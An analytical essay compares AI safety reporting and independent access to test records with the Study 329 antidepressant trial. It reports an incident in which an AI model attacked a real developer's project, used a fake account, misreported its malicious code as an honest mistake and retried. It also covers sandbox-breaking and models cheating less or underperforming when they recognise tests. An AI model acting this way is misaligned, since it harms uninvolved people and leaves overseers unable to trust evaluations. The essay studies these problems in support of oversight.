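In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts the worst run. After failing to solve its task by permitted means, Claude Mythos 5 targeted the software project of a developer unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code and used a fake account to press for its approval. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem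 an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again, but the project never accepted it.

AISI and Anthropic both published their analyses of the cybertesting incident on 23 October. AISI (2026) called the incident serious, although it found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations, and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

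The technical question was whether the model had believed that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulations for AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, but to a lesser degree.

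A developer could use the model's stated belief to justify not counting such an attack, much as the 2001 article used clinicians' opinions to discount serious adverse events. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The incident also shows how averages can hide a problem. These figures combine the counts that XenoSpectrum took from the two organisations:

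| Model | Test runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure of 8% obscures a rate of 21% for one model. Neither figure measures severity, because each counts the attack on the software project as one run, the same as a much milder breach. The 2001 article's table had a similar effect when it combined psychiatric events with headaches.

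Averaging can mislead even when every case is in the data. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) reports that mental health experts disagreed widely when they rated the safety of chatbots' answers. If half the experts consider an answer dangerous and half consider it safe, the average makes it look acceptable. The researchers found that averaged ratings were unreliable in high-risk situations.

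### What readers can detect

Study 329 only partly supports the premise that readers cannot detect a misleading report. Jureidini and Tonkin saw from the article alone that the trial had failed on its primary outcomes, but the harms the article left out were discovered only through the company's records.

System cards vary in how much they let a reader check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although some of the criteria had changed and the index covers much besides safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that the developers of 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Neither index measured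 whether the companies' disclosures were accurate.

A detailed system card can still omit a figure that readers need. The Mythos 5.2 card reports how often the model's awareness of being tested influenced its behaviour. An investigator examined the model's internal workings in each transcript (the full record of a test run), and a second AI model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. The card counts scores of 6 or more, which occurred in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Like Jureidini and Tonkin, cheema found the gap by reading the published document, but filling it would require the transcripts or further tests.

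Even the developer may be unaware of some errors in its safety report. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Nobody could have noticed this omission by reading the first disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

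No documented AI case matches Study 329. A match would require a developer that announced a favourable safety result, and records showing that the model had failed the test chosen in advance or that the developer had concealed serious harms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the case with the most similar methods, but it does not concern safety. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders have rarely seen a developer's full records. The 2001 article on Study 329 was also in print for years before litigation exposed the company's internal documents.

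Better evidence against the analogy comes from developers' disclosures that harmed their own interests. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of company standards in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

Anthropic has also published unfavourable results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed environment for testing), used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of scenarios. Publishing this figure was candid, but it also made the newer Mythos 5.2 look better, because it appeared beside that model's 3.1%. The card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview,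 is a clearer example. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as calling that model its "best-aligned" to date and also the one that probably posed its greatest alignment-related risk. These disclosures show that developers do not always hide bad results, but they cannot show how many other results stayed private.

### Where AI testing differs from a drug trial

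Outsiders can retest a released AI model, often within days, while repeating Study 329 would mean recruiting hundreds of depressed adolescents and giving many of them a drug now thought to be harmful. Some false claims about AI models are therefore easier to expose. However, a retest shows how the current version behaves, but not whether the developer reported its original test accurately. Outsiders also cannot retest a model that a company has withheld, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and may not be able to switch off a released model's safeguards as its developer can.

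Drug trials are easier to check in another respect, because drug companies file full trial reports with regulators. This is how the FDA knew by 2002 that Study 329 was negative, and how Turner and colleagues could measure selective publication. No US federal law requires AI developers to give a regulator the complete records of their safety tests, so a study like Turner's would have no such records to compare with the system cards.

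The largest difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can mislead testers. A model may underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or it may appear safer and more cooperative than it is. Drug trials can use identical capsules to keep patients from knowing which treatment they are taking, but testers have no equally reliable way to keep a model from recognising a test.

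Recent models often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily change its behaviour in all of these cases, since it could suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. The 43% in Anthropic's system card is a narrower measure that counts only transcripts in which awareness appeared to influence a choice.

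In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task designed to tempt it to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. It made little difference for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used one unusually obvious task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

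The same uncertainty affects the October accounts of the AISI incident. Newer Claude models attacked less often in replays of the incident. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the models were cautious because they had recognised a test. The newer models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. Both organisations had seen the transcripts from the original incident, and their disagreement was not about the contents.

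Honest reporting does not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 34% of situations it takes to be real and 7% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, an honest developer and an outsider who recounted every transcript would both find a rate of about 10% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34%), less than a third of the rate in real use.

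## What independent access to data can show

Independent access means that people outside a developer's control can examine the records behind its published claims. A reviewer might see only the test plan, or the full results, or the original record of every test. Outsiders obtained the records of Study 329 in stages over more than a decade, so readers can work out what each stage added.

### What each layer revealed

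The protocol and the clinical study report were enough to overturn the claim that paroxetine worked, since Le Noury and colleagues arrived at the same efficacy figures as the company. For one outcome, readers can even run the overall test that the company left out, using the number of responders in each group: 60 of 90 on paroxetine, 55 of 94 on imipramine and 48 of 87 on placebo. A chi-squared test on those counts gives P=0.27, the same as the reanalysis.

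Reassessing the harms required more detailed data. An appendix to the clinical study report listed each patient's adverse events, with the clinician's words beside the company's code. Recoding those words accounted for most of the increase in adverse events on paroxetine, from 338 to 481. Including events from the taper phase added at most 47 of the 143 extra events. The extra suicidal cases also came from the clinical study report. GSK had the appendix on its public website, so a determined reader could have done the recoding without the company's help.

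The case report forms were not public. In the forms they checked, the reanalysts found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the company's listings, or 14% of the paroxetine events on those forms. The listings also omitted 13% of the placebo events, so the comparison between the two groups hardly changed. Among the patients checked, the number of events per patient was 1.44 times as high on paroxetine as on placebo in the listings, and 1.47 times as high in the forms.

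By their own figures, Le Noury and colleagues would have found most of the added harms without the case report forms, which supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that judging harms requires the forms. The forms were most useful for establishing why patients had left the trial. The company had listed six paroxetine patients who left during the eight weeks under "intercurrent illness", a label that could cover many different reasons. After reading the forms, the reanalysts gave specific reasons for these withdrawals. They also attributed five withdrawals on paroxetine to suicidality, whereas the company had attributed none. The company had written no narrative for patients it recorded as leaving because the treatment had failed, so the forms were the only detailed account of those patients.

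The forms also showed that the listings were mostly sound, which nobody outside the company could have known beforehand. But the reanalysts did not pick their 93 patients at random, so the 14% figure may not apply to the other 182.

*Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* (Zarin and Tse, 2016) argues that simpler measures would have exposed most of the trial's problems. Zarin and Tse both worked on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials. If the company had registered its trials and their outcomes in advance, readers could have spotted the switched outcomes and asked about the unpublished trials. Patient data from one published trial cannot reveal that another trial is missing.

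Zarin and Tse also state that recategorising the suicidal events required the case report forms, but the reanalysts report that they took the clinicians' words mainly from the listings. Zarin and Tse are right, though, that data-sharing schemes often release only coded data, and nobody could have recategorised the events from a file that recorded them only as "emotional lability".

### How outsiders got the records

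The 2004 New York lawsuit accused GSK of "repeated and persistent fraud" for concealing problems with Paxil in children and adolescents. *The Troubled Life of Study 329* (Healy, 2015) reports that GSK settled for $2.5 million and a promise to make its trial data accessible. GSK then posted the results of all the trials it had sponsored, so Sugarman, Loree and colleagues could include unpublished as well as published trials in their analysis of paroxetine, *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (2014).

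Lawsuits also uncovered documents that no trial database contains. Patient data can show that an article's outcomes differ from the protocol's, but not that a company planned to limit the commercial damage or hired a writer. According to Healy, New York's case relied largely on documents from an earlier lawsuit, in which a Wyoming jury had held Paxil responsible after a man killed three relatives and himself.

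RIAT offered a way to turn such material into a corrected article, with an audit record showing the source of each part. The team reanalyzing Study 329 sent GSK its analysis plan on 28 October 2013, and Le Noury and colleagues report that the company approved it on 4 December.

GSK made the patient data available through a remote portal, open only to users it had approved. After further negotiation, it added the 77,000 pages of anonymized case report forms. The reanalysts called the portal "the periscope" because they could see only one page at a time and could not print, annotate or sort the forms. At least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms they read, and they found no pattern in the gaps. In one form, a sheet listed pages 114 to 223 as missing, with no reason given.

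Reading the forms of 93 patients took about 1,000 hours, or nearly 11 hours per patient. At that rate, all 275 would have taken about 3,000 hours. The portal also made the work less reliable, because the team could not prepare sets of forms for several people to code independently. Independent coding would have been a good defence against the charge of bias that the original authors later made.

### The equivalent layers in AI

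An AI safety test produces records that correspond roughly to those of a drug trial.

| Study 329 | AI safety test | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | System card | Gaps and contradictions in the published account |
| Protocol | Test plan fixed in advance | Whether measures or thresholds changed afterwards |
| Clinical study report with patient listings | Full results for every run and model version | Unreported failures and misleading labels |
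| Case report forms | Transcripts | Whether the results match what happened |
| No equivalent | The model without its safeguards | How the model behaves in new tests |

Of these layers, only access to the model itself helps much when a model recognises that it is being tested, because a reviewer with that access can try to design tests the model does not recognise.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) made an early case for deeper access. Outside auditors then usually had "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. The paper argued that auditors also needed to examine the model's internal workings and see information such as its training data and the developer's own test results. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) focused on researchers who work without a company's invitation. It proposed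 a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer affected.

Some access has since become deeper. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

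In one case, an outsider has compared a developer's internal report with the public version, much as critics compared the clinical study report with the 2001 article. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

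Anthropic's public statement gave an accurate central estimate but omitted the uncertainty around it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold. This discrepancy is much smaller than the one in Study 329, and it became public within three months because Anthropic let METR read the private report and publish its disagreement.

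### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The new terms remove the veto Anthropic had over publication of an earlier review. Anthropic could also redact any part of that review, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing.

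OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements with GSK's.

| | GSK's portal | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The team volunteered; GSK approved its access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Patient data and case report forms | Internal tools, data and staff | Model versions, training and test data, monitoring records and staff, within an agreed scope |
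| Copying | No printing, one page at a time | METR works on company equipment | Apollo's team works inside OpenAI |
| Control of publication | The team published its findings and its coding | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Both AI companies give evaluators more access than GSK gave the reanalysts, including staff to question and models to test. But the public gets less access than it did with Study 329. Anyone can download the reanalysts' coding of that trial and change it, while readers of an embedded evaluator's report mostly have to trust the evaluator.

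METR's first large assessment under these terms shows how much evidence can be missing from a published report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though not METR's main conclusions about risk. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second reader would be most useful.

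Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditing works when there are settled standards to audit against, and that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI has none yet. Until it has them, Cotra argues, an evaluator's verdict is a private judgement that other researchers cannot test or build on. Study 329 supports this argument, because the dispute over its harms became tractable only when both sides could cite data on the same patients.

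Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR has too few people and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. The last point is the hardest to answer, since a company can withdraw voluntary access when the findings become inconvenient. But the access still has some value while it lasts, as METR's published disagreement over the early-warning threshold shows.

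OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

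A dispute the month before makes the rule on conversations more important. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he had communicated with it.

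The published accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reason to punish a leak, and an employee can break a rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell outsiders. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Much of what outsiders know about Study 329's article comes from internal documents and from testimony that a court had to compel from people who worked on it.

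### Legal powers of inspection

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to examine general-purpose AI models without the provider's consent. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

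The United States has no such law, but members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

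The FDA knew that Study 329 had failed, but this did not correct the article that doctors were reading. An inspector who finds a similar discrepancy in a system card will help the card's readers only if the law lets the inspector publish the finding.

### Objections to opening the records

Trade secrets are the main reason AI companies give for limiting access. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. But the company that benefits from a redaction also decides on it. One safeguard is to let the evaluator read the full text and assess the scope of the redactions and the reasons given for them. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

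Study 329 also suggests that outsiders can learn a lot without the most sensitive records. Its patient listings, which gave a few words on each event, revealed far more than the much longer case report forms. A developer could likewise publish a line for each test run with the model version, the score and a short description of what happened. The comparison is imperfect because clinicians at academic centres wrote Study 329's descriptions before the company coded them, whereas a developer or its own model would describe the AI tests. Somebody independent would still need to check a sample of those descriptions against the transcripts.

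Hazardous content gives AI developers a stronger reason for secrecy than any in Study 329. A transcript of a successful hacking test may contain a working attack, and a reviewer may have to read it to judge whether the developer scored the test correctly. Sharing such records also creates another place from which they could be stolen. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses.

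Letting reviewers read records in a secure room, but not remove them, addresses part of this objection and most of the privacy objection. Test transcripts often contain no real person's data, but conversations with users would need names removed, as GSK did with its records. The problems with the periscope show that reviewers need to be able to search, annotate and compare records, and to give the same records to several people.

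Reviewing the data also takes time. METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 1,100 hours. The RIAT team spent about as long on a third of its case report forms. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so reviewers must read samples and use AI models to search the rest. They also have to check the search, since Anthropic's own first search missed an incident.

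Finally, the reviewers may be biased. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledged that some of their team had come together because of doubts about the published article. Preregistration, or filing an analysis plan before seeing the data, limits how far a reviewer can steer the result. It worked imperfectly for Study 329 because the clinical study report was already public and Jureidini had been criticising the article for ten years. A reviewer of unpublished transcripts could file a plan without knowing the results.

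Using several independent teams would be a better safeguard than looking for one perfectly neutral team, which is hard to find. If the teams classify the same transcripts separately, their disagreements show which findings depend on judgement. They also need to use different methods and come from different social circles. METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both companies.
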